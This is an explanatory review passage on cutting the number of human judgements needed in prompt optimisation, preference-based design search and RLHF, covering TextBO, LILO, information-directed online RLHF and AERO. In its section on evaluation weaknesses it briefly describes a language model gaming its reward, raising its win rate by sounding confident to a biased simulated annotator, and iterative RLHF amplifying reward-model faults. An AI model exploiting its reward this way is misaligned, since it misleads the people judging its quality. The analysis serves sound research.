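TextBO improves the prompt from which an image model makes an advertisement. A *critic*, a language model that also takes images as input, suggests changes and compares the results. If the prompt asks for a simple photo of a plant-based burger on a white plate, the critic might suggest showing people enjoying it at a barbecue, and the rewritten prompt adds grill marks, summer light and friends. Such a suggestion is called a *textual gradient*, by analogy with the gradient in ordinary optimisation, the direction in which a function rises fastest.

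One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The critic proposes N separate edits to the current prompt.
2. It applies each edit, and the image model renders the N new prompts.
3. The critic compares the images two at a time in a knockout tournament, and the winner's prompt becomes the current one.
4. The process repeats from the start until it has run G times.
5. Only the final winner goes to the customers for a score. If the score is no better than the last one, the search returns to the earlier prompt.

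In the advertising experiments, N and G were both 5, so each advertisement shown to the customers was chosen from 25. Five of these searches ran in parallel from different starting prompts, for ten rounds. After every round, the critic compared the five best and five worst advertisements so far and noted what distinguished them, such as warm lighting or people eating together. These notes guided the edits in all five searches. A campaign therefore used 50 evaluations and 1,250 images.

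Unlike the searches for an exoskeleton setting, the loop has no explicit surrogate model, only the critic's opinions.

### Best-of-N as exploration

A critic that always chose the image it rated highest on average would never take a chance on something unusual. Kang and Yoganarasimhan argue that choosing the best of N noisy ratings solves this, because it imitates the upper confidence bound. They model the critic's rating of edit i as

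rating = μᵢ + ξᵢ σᵢ

where μᵢ is the expected quality, σᵢ is the uncertainty and ξᵢ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The largest of N such draws tends to be close to q(N), the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N. A lucky draw raises the rating most when σᵢ is large. With enough edits, the winner is therefore close to the edit with the highest value of

μᵢ + q(N) σᵢ

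This is an upper confidence bound with a multiple of q(N).

The two advertisements from the introduction can represent two kinds of edit. Safe edits have a predicted score of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while risky edits have a predicted score of 0.50 and an uncertainty of 0.20. If the critic rates one of each, the risky edit scores higher 31% of the time. If it rates 32 of each, the best safe edit scores about 0.70 on average and the best risky edit about 0.91, so the highest-rated edit is nearly always a risky one.

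The multiple grows very slowly, on the order of √(ln N):

| Edits per step, N | 5 | 8 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration weight, q(N) | 0.84 | 1.15 | 2.15 | 3.09 |

Going from 8 edits to 64 requires eight times as many images but does not quite double the exploration weight. With N = 5, as in the experiments, TextBO explores only mildly.

In the theorem, as N grows without bound and the edits then shrink towards zero, the direction of the winning edit converges to the direction in which the upper confidence bound rises fastest. The proof's most doubtful assumption is that the critic's random error is proportional to its real uncertainty; the formula uses σ for both. If the critic gives the same wrong answer every time about an advertisement unlike any that customers have scored, its random error is zero even though its uncertainty ought to be large.

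Suppose the random error is 0.10 for both kinds of edit, whatever the true uncertainty. The best of 32 safe edits then scores about 0.81 and the best of 32 risky ones about 0.71. A safe edit usually scores highest, and generating more edits will not change that. Alternatively, the critic's errors could be largest on confusing images, such as those with garbled lettering. Picking the highest-scoring image from many would then favour images that the critic overrates, which is a form of over-optimisation.

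An upper confidence bound also needs the uncertainty to fall as results come in. The critic receives the results through its notes, and according to the description of the algorithm, it uses those notes when it compares images. But the comparison prompt that Kang and Yoganarasimhan print contains only the two images and a question about which would get more clicks on Instagram. If they ran it as printed, the customers' scores could not have affected the tournaments, and the search could have learned only through the edits.

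The limits are also far from practice. An edit cannot shrink towards nothing, since the smallest change is one word or symbol. The proof also requires at least one edit to point close to the best direction in the space of embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. A random direction is within 45 degrees of the best one a quarter of the time in two dimensions, but only about once in 134 tries in ten dimensions. Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions or more, so five random edits would almost certainly all miss. The critic's edits are not random, though, and its general knowledge of what makes a good advertisement probably explains more of TextBO's performance than the theorem does.

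Kang and Yoganarasimhan also say that TextBO inherits the regret guarantees of Bayesian optimisation, up to constants and approximation error. Those guarantees apply to a method that finds the highest upper confidence bound among all the options. A result about the direction of one small step does not show that TextBO does this, so the case for TextBO has to rest on its experiments.

### Eight campaigns with simulated customers

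The advertisements were for eight invented products: a plant-based burger, earbuds, an electric SUV, an eco-lodge, a banking app, a meditation app, a watch and project-management software. Simulated personas, rather than people, rated them. Each persona was based on one person in Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered 500 survey questions each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used that person's answers to rate an advertisement as that person might, from 1 (would ignore it or find it annoying) to 5 (almost certain to click). Each evaluation averaged the ratings of 200 personas, and the final scores came from 411 personas that the search had not used.

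For each product, a model wrote 64 detailed prompts from a creative brief. TextBO started from the five whose advertisements scored worst, so that a lucky start could not explain its results. The best of the 64 served as one baseline.

The other comparison was with a prompt optimiser. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, in which a model reads the record of its own attempts, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. GEPA also keeps a pool of prompts that each do best on some of the tasks, so that it can combine their strengths. Kang and Yoganarasimhan had to remove the pool because an advertising platform reports only an average over everyone who saw the advertisement. Without it, GEPA is the same as TextBO with N = 1 and G = 1, which makes one edit and one image before every test. The comparison is therefore a good measure of what the extra search between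 tests adds, but a poor one of how TextBO compares with GEPA in its usual form.

These are the average scores across the eight campaigns, recalculated from the individual results because the printed averages do not always match them:

| Evaluations per campaign | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, adapted | 2.764 | 2.951 | 2.997 | 3.046 | 3.060 | 3.081 |
| TextBO | 2.764 | 2.953 | 3.000 | 3.079 | 3.108 | 3.155 |

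The best of the original 64 averaged 3.011. TextBO finished ahead of GEPA in all eight campaigns, which would happen once in 256 times if the two were equally good. It beat the best of the 64 in seven campaigns and fell just short in the one for the banking app (3.024 against 3.030). Its total gain was 23.5% larger than GEPA's, though the difference was 0.074 points on a scale where 3 means it is hard to say whether the persona would click.

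After ten evaluations, TextBO was level with the other methods, even though it had generated 25 times as many images. It took the lead only later, although the paper describes it as making faster early gains. Perhaps the search needs some results to work from before the extra edits are worth making.

A bigger concern is that Gemini 2.5 Flash played both the critic and the customers. The critic was in effect predicting its own ratings, and would presumably be worse at predicting those of real people. Kang and Yoganarasimhan cite a proof by Kang that replacing people with personas is like running the test on a different population, such as people in Jakarta instead of New York, provided that the optimiser sees only averages and the scores do not depend on which method made the advertisement. That makes the comparison valid for some population, but here the population is simulated by the same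 model as the critic.

They partly addressed this in a second experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the critic and Gemini, without personas, as the judge. TextBO passed the best of 64 by the third round. But they did not run GEPA in this experiment, so we can't tell whether the search between tests still helped when the critic and the judge were different models. A single judge that always gives an image the same score is also easier to learn than a varied population.

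### Adding the search to the full GEPA

Kang and Yoganarasimhan also put their search inside the full version of GEPA and tested it on tasks that a computer can score. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, HoVer asks whether a claim is supported by several articles, and Pupa asks for good answers to private requests without leaking personal details to an untrusted model. The system doing the tasks was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. After 7,500 evaluations the scores were:

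| | HotpotQA | HoVer | Pupa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 56.67 | 41.33 | 66.58 |
| GEPA | 57.67 | 46.33 | 76.86 |
| GEPA with TextBO's search | 59.67 | 49.00 | 82.53 |

The difference is in the same direction on all three test sets, but HotpotQA and HoVer have only 300 items each, and the gaps there are six questions and eight claims. A score near 58% on 300 items has a 95% margin of error of about 5.6 points. The paper calls the gains significant because benchmark scores often have margins of one or two points, but only much larger test sets have margins that small. Pupa's gap is more convincing, at 5.67 points on 221 items.

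These results also provide little evidence about how to use fewer human judgements, because a project that could collect 7,500 of them per prompt would not be short of evaluations.

### Turning comments into comparisons

People can often say more about their preferences than a comparison captures. Someone choosing a car design might say that weight matters little as long as the crash results are good, which settles many comparisons at once. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on such remarks.

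One test problem is the design of the side of a car. The settings are the thicknesses of seven parts, and a simulator uses them to calculate 11 outcomes, such as the car's weight and the force on a crash-test dummy. In each round, the simulator runs a batch of designs and a language model generates two questions about the results, which a person answers in their own words. The model then uses all the answers so far to predict which outcome the person would prefer in each of 64 pairs of past outcomes. A Gaussian process learns from these predictions as if the person had made the comparisons, and an acquisition function chooses the next batch of designs.

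Unlike TextBO, this method keeps an explicit estimate of uncertainty, and one experiment shows why that may matter. Kobalczyk and colleagues had the language model propose the next designs itself, using the Gaussian process's estimated utilities. This version sometimes started well when the outcomes had meaningful names, but it improved little in later rounds. Writing prompts for advertisements draws more on a model's general knowledge than choosing seven thicknesses does, so this may be less of a problem for TextBO.

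The person in these experiments was again simulated, using Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The model received a description of the utility function and the exact utility of every outcome, with instructions not to reveal the formula. A second copy of the model labelled the pairs. On three synthetic problems, its labels were about 85% accurate in the first round and more than 90% accurate later. If the errors were independent, 64 labels with 85% accuracy would carry about as much information as 25 perfect ones. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because misreading one comment can cause similar errors in many labels, and the Gaussian process does not account for this.

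The table shows the best true utility each method found on those three problems with two pieces of feedback per round. The baselines received error-free comparisons or exact scores, which is better feedback than people could give.

| Simulated person's preferences | Round | Comments (LILO) | Comparisons | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a target | 2 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Close to a target | 8 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
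| Above a set of thresholds | 2 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Above a set of thresholds | 8 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| High on every outcome | 2 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| High on every outcome | 8 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

LILO's lead was by far the largest in the first problem, where the simulated person's opening message, which the researchers had written in advance, gave the exact target for every outcome. The language model could label pairs correctly by arithmetic, while for the baselines the target had to be inferred from comparisons and scores. In the second problem, the message gave the thresholds. A real user who could state a target this precisely would hardly need a method for learning preferences, since a program could calculate the distance from the target directly. The third problem is a fairer test because the message said only that every outcome should be high, and LILO's advantage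 there was small.

Across all ten problems, one comment per round worked at least as well as 8 to 16 comparisons or scores per round, especially at the start. The advantage shrank over time, and in runs of 16 rounds the baselines caught up with LILO and sometimes overtook it. Kobalczyk and colleagues attribute this to language models' limited ability to learn from a growing record of examples. It may also be because a general comment quickly rules out bad designs but does not settle which of two good ones is better, as another comparison can.

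LILO did worse when the language model gave numerical scores instead of pairwise labels. Replacing the model that labelled the pairs with Qwen3-14B or Llama 4 Scout made little difference, so LILO does not seem to need the same model to write and read the comments.

People may not be able to describe their own preferences as well as the simulation did, since its answers were based on the true utilities and never misstated them. People often recognise what they like more easily than they can explain it, and in He and colleagues' study, real annotators' explanations improved the predictions only slightly. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave studies with human decision makers to future work.

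### Changing the unit of cost

Which optimiser scores higher can depend on whether a benchmark counts evaluations or generated images. After 50 evaluations per campaign, TextBO scored 3.155 and the adapted GEPA 3.081, but TextBO had generated 1,250 images by then and GEPA only 50. At 50 images, TextBO had tested only two advertisements. It scored 2.953 after 125 images and needed more than 500 to reach GEPA's 3.081.

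The next table shows what each method had used by the end of the round in which its average score first passed 3.08. The call count assumes the critic judged every tournament match twice, with the images in both orders, and excludes calls for the notes after each round. The last row is for a hypothetical case in which people gave the ratings.

| Cost measure | GEPA, adapted | TextBO |
|---|---|---|
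| Evaluations | 45 | 25 |
| Rounds of testing | 9 | 5 |
| Images | 45 | 625 |
| Model calls for the search | 135 | 2,875 |
| Model calls including simulated customers | 9,135 | 7,875 |
| Human hours, at ten seconds per rating | 25 | 13.9 |

GEPA makes three calls per evaluation: one to suggest an edit, one to rewrite the prompt and one to produce the image. TextBO makes 25 of each and then 40 comparisons. Counting only these calls, GEPA is far more efficient. But each evaluation also took 200 calls to simulate the customers, and including those puts TextBO ahead again. A benchmark that reports "model calls" therefore has to specify which calls are included.

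In the table, TextBO saved 20 evaluations and generated 580 more images, or 29 extra images for each evaluation saved. If generating an image and having the critic assess it costs five cents, TextBO is cheaper whenever an evaluation costs more than $1.45. A panel of 200 people would cost much more. So would a live campaign, because reliably distinguishing an advertisement with a 1% click rate from one with a 1.1% click rate takes about 160,000 views of each. TextBO also finishes sooner when every round of tests takes a week.

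Even "evaluation" is not a fixed unit, because someone has to decide how many ratings go into one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, set this number from a short trial. Their method, BudgetAPO, first runs the starting prompt on 16 test items and measures the standard deviation σ of the scores. To get an average with a standard error of τ, it then needs

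items per candidate = (σ / τ)²

With σ = 0.48 and τ = 0.10, this gives 23 items. BudgetAPO uses between 10 and 30 items per candidate and tests every candidate on the same ones, so that differences between items are not mistaken for differences between prompts. A budget of 250 calls, with two new candidates per step, allows 11 steps at 10 items per candidate but only four at 25.

The personas' ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so by the same formula TextBO could have reached a standard error of 0.10 with about 26 personas instead of 200. But that error would have been too large to reliably detect the typical improvement in a campaign after the first round, which was only about 0.06. Even 200 personas give a standard error of 0.036. As improvements get smaller, each one takes many more ratings to detect.

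The size of the budget matters as well as the unit. *GEPA* reports better final results than a leading rival prompt optimiser and a reinforcement learning method that used 24,000 attempts at the tasks. When Liu and colleagues allowed only 250 calls, GEPA returned its starting prompt unchanged in 86% of 105 runs, because its first validation pass can take several hundred calls. Its average score was 59.9%, compared with 59.0% for the starting prompt and 63.5% for BudgetAPO. Liu and colleagues counted calls to the model doing the task but not the optimiser's own calls. This is reasonable when people have to grade every answer, but it would leave out most of the calls TextBO makes in its search.

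In LILO, one comment may replace 8 to 16 comparisons, but it also takes longer, and Kobalczyk and colleagues did not measure how much longer. The spoken explanations that He and colleagues collected took about five times as long per item as choices alone. At that ratio, comments would save between 38% and 69% of a person's time. But if a comparison takes ten seconds, 16 of them take less than three minutes, and someone who spends four minutes studying a table of results and writing a comment would have finished sooner by making the comparisons. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* needed almost two minutes per comparison, so the same four-minute comment would save them at least 11 minutes.

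## Training a language model on fewer human choices

TextBO and LILO each search for one good advertisement or design. RLHF needs far more judgements because it has to improve a model's answers to all kinds of prompts. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model that did as well after fewer than 20,000 choices as a model trained with conventional RLHF did after 200,000. All the choices came from a simulated annotator. The researchers also project that a million choices could match a billion under conventional training.

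### The experiment

The team started with a Gemma model of about nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that had already learned to imitate good answers but had no training on human preferences. The 202,000 prompts came from an internal collection and covered topics including writing, coding, mathematics and summarising. The team used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning the methods and 1,000 for the final test. Each training prompt got one query, a choice between two of the model's answers. The team collected choices in batches of 64, so 20,000 choices make up about 313 batches.

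The simulated annotator is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scores both answers, and one is then chosen at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. Using a model much larger than the Gemma model was a sensible precaution, because people's preferences are probably also too complex for a small model to represent fully.

The trained model and the original each answer the 1,000 test prompts. For each prompt, the simulated annotator gives the probability that it would prefer the trained model's answer. The win rate, which measures progress, is the average of these probabilities, so an unchanged model scores 50%.

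### Old answers or fresh ones

Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

| Procedure | Who writes the answers for comparison | When the models learn | Which pair goes to the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | Once, after all the choices | A random one |
| Periodic | The latest retrained model | From scratch, after every 25,600 choices | A random one |
| Online | The current model | A little, after every 64 choices | A random one |
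| Information-directed | The current model | A little, after every 64 choices | The one with the most disagreement among reward models |

Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons from the original model's answers, and these comparisons go out of date as the language model improves. Periodic RLHF collects new comparisons from the improved model. More frequent retraining works better but takes more computation, because the language model and the reward model start again from scratch each time. With a period of 25,600 choices, periodic RLHF was still identical to offline RLHF at 20,000 choices, because it had not yet collected any from an improved model. Online RLHF avoids the restarts by adjusting both models slightly after every batch.

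The online procedure also gets more training out of each human choice by adding pairs of answers that no annotator sees. It generates 16 answers to each prompt and sends two to the annotator. It then trains the language model on that pair and on the pair that the reward model scores highest and lowest. Next it generates 16 answers to each of 64 more prompts and trains on the highest-scoring answer against the lowest and the second highest against the second lowest.

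The online procedure generates 32 answers per choice, or 640,000 for 20,000 choices. The offline procedure generates two answers for each query and two more when it trains the language model, or about 800,000 for 200,000 choices. Online training therefore used fewer human choices without generating more answers in total. At $1 per choice and one cent per answer, online training would cost $26,400 and offline training $208,000, excluding the computation for training.

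### A small push that prevents collapse

The language model learns from a signal attached to each answer. When answer Y competes with another answer and the reward model gives Y a probability p of winning, the signal is

p − ½ + ε

A positive signal makes the model more likely to write Y, and a negative one makes it less likely. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a running average of its own recent versions. Asghari and colleagues call the small positive constant ε an "affirmative nudge".

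The procedure trains on every pair in both orders. If p is 0.7 for the better answer, the two signals without the nudge are +0.2 and −0.2. With a nudge of ε = 0.05 (an invented value), they are +0.25 and −0.15. Training still favours the better answer, but it now reinforces good answers more strongly than it suppresses bad ones.

Without the nudge, online training improved the model for a while, and then the win rate plunged. Lowering the learning rate delayed the plunge, and the team could also return to a version from before it, but both remedies gave worse results than the nudge. Asghari and colleagues do not explain the collapse, but research on related training methods suggests a reason. Training changes the logarithm of an answer's probability, which can rise no higher than zero but can fall without limit, so training can keep making a bad answer less likely indefinitely. *Tapered Off-Policy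 REINFORCE* (2025) describes this as a destructive force on the model's parameters that eventually leads to degenerate output. Lowering the probability of a bad answer also raises the probability of other answers, which may not be good.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) tested almost the same adjustment in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. In the standard method, the signal is the reward minus the average reward for that problem. All seven runs with this signal collapsed, while seven runs that added 0.1 to it were more stable. Larger additions kept training stable but slowed it.

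Their theory concerns a model that learns from answers by another model or by an older version of itself. When a model trains on a random sample of its own current answers, adding a constant to every signal has no effect on average, because the probabilities always sum to one and the extra pushes cancel out. Online RLHF uses fresh answers, but its training pairs are far from a random sample, because the procedure selects answers with extreme scores and builds every answer from only the five most likely options at each step. The pushes therefore need not cancel, so the theory may still apply, and this probably explains why the nudge has a lasting effect.

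*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that Arnal and colleagues' adjustment is equivalent to training against the most pessimistic reward model that still fits the data. This guards against answers that an ordinary reward model overrates.

### Asking where the reward models disagree

Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs. To find the most informative pair, the information-directed procedure needs an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty about each one. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, the same team (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) had found that uncertainty estimates greatly reduced the number of queries needed to train a good reward model, but had left the language model itself unchanged.

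Both studies use an *epistemic neural network*, which can give many plausible scores for an answer instead of one. In the 2026 version, a large shared network processes the prompt and the answer, and 100 small networks, or heads, each turn the result into a score. Each head adds together a part with fixed random weights and a part that learns from the annotator's choices. Where there are plenty of choices, the learning part compensates for the random part and the heads give similar scores, but elsewhere the random parts still affect the scores, so they differ. This design adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. One more head supplies the ordinary reward that trains the language model.

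For each of the 120 pairs, every head predicts the probability that the first answer wins. The procedure calculates the variance of the 100 predictions and sends the annotator the pair with the highest variance. Here is an invented example with four heads and four answers:

| Pair | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
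| A against C | 12% | 27% | 73% | 88% | 50% | 0.099 |
| A against D | 85% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 90% | 0.001 |

A against B and A against C have the same average prediction, but the variance rule selects A and C for comparison. If the annotator prefers A, heads 3 and 4 become more credible. Weighting each head by the probability it gave to that choice raises the average prediction from 50% to 70%. The rise equals the variance divided by the average, 0.099 / 0.5 ≈ 0.20, so the variance measures how far an answer can move the prediction.

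A choice between A and B would change nothing under this weighting. The actual method adjusts each head by a training step, so a random choice could still push all the heads in an arbitrary direction. Asking about such a pair can therefore add noise as well as waste a query.

In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about water-rich vegetables is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest is "positive" and "Neutral". The reward model used to choose these pairs had not yet learned from any choices, so disagreement among its heads came entirely from their random weights and shows only that the shared network represents the two answers differently. Avoiding near-duplicates is useful, but a simpler measure of difference might do it as well, and the study did not include one.

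High uncertainty is also not always worth resolving. Li and Yan (2025) proved in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that some methods can waste many queries on the wrong uncertainties. These methods favour answers that might be very good, then draw both answers in a query from the same model. For example, suppose one possible answer has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. If the good answer has not yet come up, the method can keep comparing the two bad ones, which provides no information about how either compares with the good one. With rewards capped at 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1 for moving away from the original model, the method has at least a 16% chance of still being stuck after 11,000 queries.

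To remedy this, Li and Yan compare an answer from the current model with one from the previous version. The variance rule avoids part of the problem by measuring uncertainty about the comparison itself, but it can still select two poor answers that the language model would soon have stopped writing anyway.

### Where the tenfold saving came from

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier methods for choosing queries reduced the number of human choices needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts. In their own win-rate curves, offline RLHF is well below the other three procedures and information-directed exploration is at the top. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, likewise observes that periodic and plain online RLHF help but do not match information-directed exploration. Online updating and the choice of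 pairs therefore both contributed, but the study does not quantify their separate effects.

Most of the difference between the online and information-directed curves should come from how the pairs are chosen, because the two procedures train in nearly the same way. The information-directed procedure also has a more complex reward head, but the team found that such a head did not improve the other procedures. Some other experiments, however, have found that selecting pairs at random works just as well.

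Online RLHF used fresh answers, frequent updates, the nudge and the extra training pairs picked by the reward model, while offline RLHF used none of these. Some of online RLHF's advantage could come from the nudge or the extra pairs, which an offline procedure might also be able to use. However, the team let the offline procedure keep the best of its saved versions, so a late collapse would not have counted against it.

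The reward model also mattered. When the team updated the language model directly from the annotator's choices, as DPO does, it did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with the full online procedure. A direct method has no reward model to grade the extra pairs.

### Projecting a thousandfold saving

To estimate what would happen with more data, Asghari and colleagues fitted this curve to the offline and the information-directed results:

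win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^−b

Here n is the number of choices, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each procedure. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the rate of losses by 10^−b, so a larger b means faster improvement. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline choices that would match n information-directed ones. That number grows as n raised to the information-directed b divided by the offline b.

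The projection has 20,000 choices matching 200,000 and a million matching a billion, which implies a ratio of about 2.18. Starting from the same tenfold saving at 20,000, other ratios would give very different results at a million:

| Ratio of the two values of b | Offline choices that match one million | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 times |
| 2 | 500 million | 500 times |
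| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000 times |

The offline data end at 200,000 choices, so the projection extends that curve to 5,000 times that number. A modest error in either value of b would change the projected saving severalfold.

The curve also assumes that both procedures would eventually win every comparison, which cannot happen on these prompts. When a prompt has one short correct answer and both models give it, the win rate for that prompt is 50%. If a tenth of the prompts were like this, no model could score above 95%. The model's size, nine billion parameters, may lower the limit further. Once a curve levels off, the saving stops being a useful measure. If offline RLHF levelled off below the information-directed procedure, no number of offline choices would match it and the saving would be infinite. If both levelled off at the same win rate, further choices would improve neither.

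Even before that, a large saving in choices can correspond to a small difference in quality. With b = 0.1, ten times as much data lowers the rate of losses from 30% to 24%. Asghari and colleagues cite earlier research in which conventional RLHF gained little from much more preference data. When the baseline improves that slowly, a slightly better method can appear to save a very large number of choices.

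### Putting people in the loop

If people made the choices, training would have to stop 313 times to wait for a batch of 64 choices. If batches arrived weekly, like the deliveries Lambert describes, the waiting would take six years. If 64 people were on call and each chose within two minutes, the waiting would total about ten and a half hours, but one slow person would delay the whole batch. Arnal and colleagues point out that human feedback can take minutes or hours to arrive, which makes training only on fresh answers very inefficient or infeasible.

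Larger batches would be more practical, since 20,000 choices take only 20 rounds at 1,000 choices per batch. Asghari and colleagues did not test batches this large with their online procedures, so it is unclear how much of the saving would remain. Larger batches might affect the choice of pairs less than they affect how up to date the answers are, because each prompt gets only one query and picking a pair for one prompt does not depend on the answer to another in the same batch.

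The simulated annotator's random choices also match the reward model's assumptions exactly, because they all come from one set of scores through the Bradley–Terry formula. Real raters want different things. If half of them prefer short answers and half prefer detailed ones, the heads will converge on 50% and the procedure will stop selecting pairs to test preferences about length. That is the right response if the aim is to predict an average rater, but the model will not learn to satisfy either group. In one respect, real raters might find the task easier than usual, since high-variance pairs tend to differ in substance and people should judge them more consistently than near-copies.

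A more serious weakness of the evaluation is that the same simulated annotator made the training choices and calculated the win rates. If it overrates a confident tone, the language model can raise its win rate by learning to sound more confident, whether or not people like the result. The prompts include maths problems with definite answers, which would have allowed a partly independent check. Asghari and colleagues show one such problem, which the information-directed model solves and the offline model gets wrong, but they do not report accuracy across the maths prompts.

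Repeated updating can make faults in a reward model worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a loop in which the language model finds poor answers that the reward model overrates, those answers fill the next round of training data, and retraining reinforces the error. In the paper's small-scale experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what the judges wanted. Penalising the language model for answers that would distort the reward model's next update prevented the problem. This problem differs from the sudden collapse that the nudge prevents, and it would be harder to notice because the reward model's scores stay high.

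### Leaving the easier prompts to the reward model

Asghari and colleagues ask the annotator about every training prompt, including those where the heads already agree. They suggest that future work also choose which prompts to ask about. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) send the annotator only the prompts with high disagreement and let the reward model label the rest.

The language model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each of 20 heads votes for the answer it scores highest. The disagreement is the entropy of the votes:

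disagreement = − Σ v × ln(v)

where v is the share of the votes for each answer. If all 20 heads choose the same answer, the disagreement is 0. A split of 17 to 3 gives 0.42, close to the median in the experiments, and a split of 10 to 10 gives 0.69. For each batch of 128 prompts, AERO finds the threshold that best separates high from low disagreement.

For a prompt above the threshold, AERO picks one head at random and takes the answer it scores highest. It pairs this with the answer for which the heads' estimates of the score difference vary most, and the annotator chooses between the two. Below the threshold, AERO takes the pair on which the heads are most confident on average and labels it itself. The language model trains on both kinds of label through DPO, but the heads train only on the annotator's labels, so they do not learn from their own mistakes. During the first eight batches,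 AERO sends every prompt to the annotator, because the heads need some data before their agreement is informative.

Singhal and colleagues tested AERO on three small language models, using another reward model as the annotator. They mainly compared it with online DPO, which compares two random answers, and SEA, an earlier method that also uses 20 heads to choose its queries. The next table gives the final scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a separate model judges answers against GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length. The number of annotator choices is in brackets.

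| Model | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.06% | 8.81% (64,000) | 11.54% (45,300) | 11.71% (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.14% | 12.85% (64,000) | 14.23% (45,300) | 15.32% (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.71% | 40.47% (38,400) | 44.36% (27,300) | 44.39% (18,300) |

On AlpacaEval, AERO scored at least as well as SEA with 30% to 40% fewer choices, but its lead is clear only on Qwen, and the 8B results come from a single run. These results are better evidence than a win rate from the training annotator because AlpacaEval's judge did not supply the training labels, though the judge is still a model. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, the 8B model's style-corrected score was 17.0% before any training and 17.2% after training with AERO.

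The labels AERO makes itself are not very accurate. When Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of them against the annotator, 76.4% matched, even though these were the pairs on which the heads were most confident. The heads share one underlying network and learn from the same choices, so they can all make the same mistake. Some methods for combining human and automated ratings correct for such errors statistically, but AERO does not.

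Which prompts went to the annotator still mattered. When Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts at random, the win rate was lower at every budget they compared. But AERO may still send too many prompts. Its threshold sent about 46% of them to the annotator, and after 500 batches and roughly 27,000 choices, the Llama-3.2-1B model had a win rate of about 64% against its original version. In a single run that sent only the 15% with the most disagreement, the win rate was 66% after 10,400 choices. Sending 65% required 39,800 choices and gave a win rate of 67%. Choices beyond the first 10,000 or so seem to have had little effect on the win rate as judged by the training annotator.

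The annotator in these experiments always makes the same choice for the same pair, so the experiments cannot show how well AERO works with inconsistent people. They also poorly test one of its safeguards, which discards a pair if most heads put the probability of preferring one response between 29% and 71%, on the assumption that people would be split. A consistent annotator has a definite preference even on those pairs, so its choices could have helped train the heads. The safeguard gave a small improvement and might help more with real raters.

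AERO's extra computation is cheap compared with human judgement. Over three runs on the 1B model, it generated ten times as many answers as online DPO and needed 110,200 fewer human choices. It used about 160 GPU-hours rather than 67. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the extra computation costs $186, so AERO is cheaper if each choice costs more than about a fifth of a cent.

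## Does choosing comparisons beat picking them at random?

Picking comparisons at random is hard to get wrong and needs no extra computation. A rule for choosing them is worthwhile only if it saves enough judgements to justify the computation it adds. Two studies reached different conclusions about whether such rules save any. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, trained better models on 5,000 to 10,000 chosen pairs of answers than on 60,000 random ones. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent gain, and choosing the comparisons made each training cycle take about 20.2 times as long.

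Earlier results were mixed too. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents for Atari games and simulated robots. They kept several reward models and asked people about the comparisons on which the models' predictions varied most. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025), this made the results worse in some tasks. In 2024, William Muldrew and colleagues proposed a selection rule for DPO. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rule did well on the model Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B.

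### Information and quality gaps

A vote on a pair that splits people 50/50 gives more than five times as much information about the scores as a vote on a pair that splits them 95/5 (0.25 versus 0.0475 by the p(1 − p) measure from the introduction).

*D-optimal design* extends this idea to many pairs at once. Suppose an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, and let z be the list of differences between two answers' features. Each vote on the pair adds p(1 − p) zzᵀ to the *Fisher information matrix* H, a table of how much the votes so far reveal about the weights. The design chooses votes that make the determinant of H as large as possible, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. One more vote multiplies the determinant by

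1 + p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z

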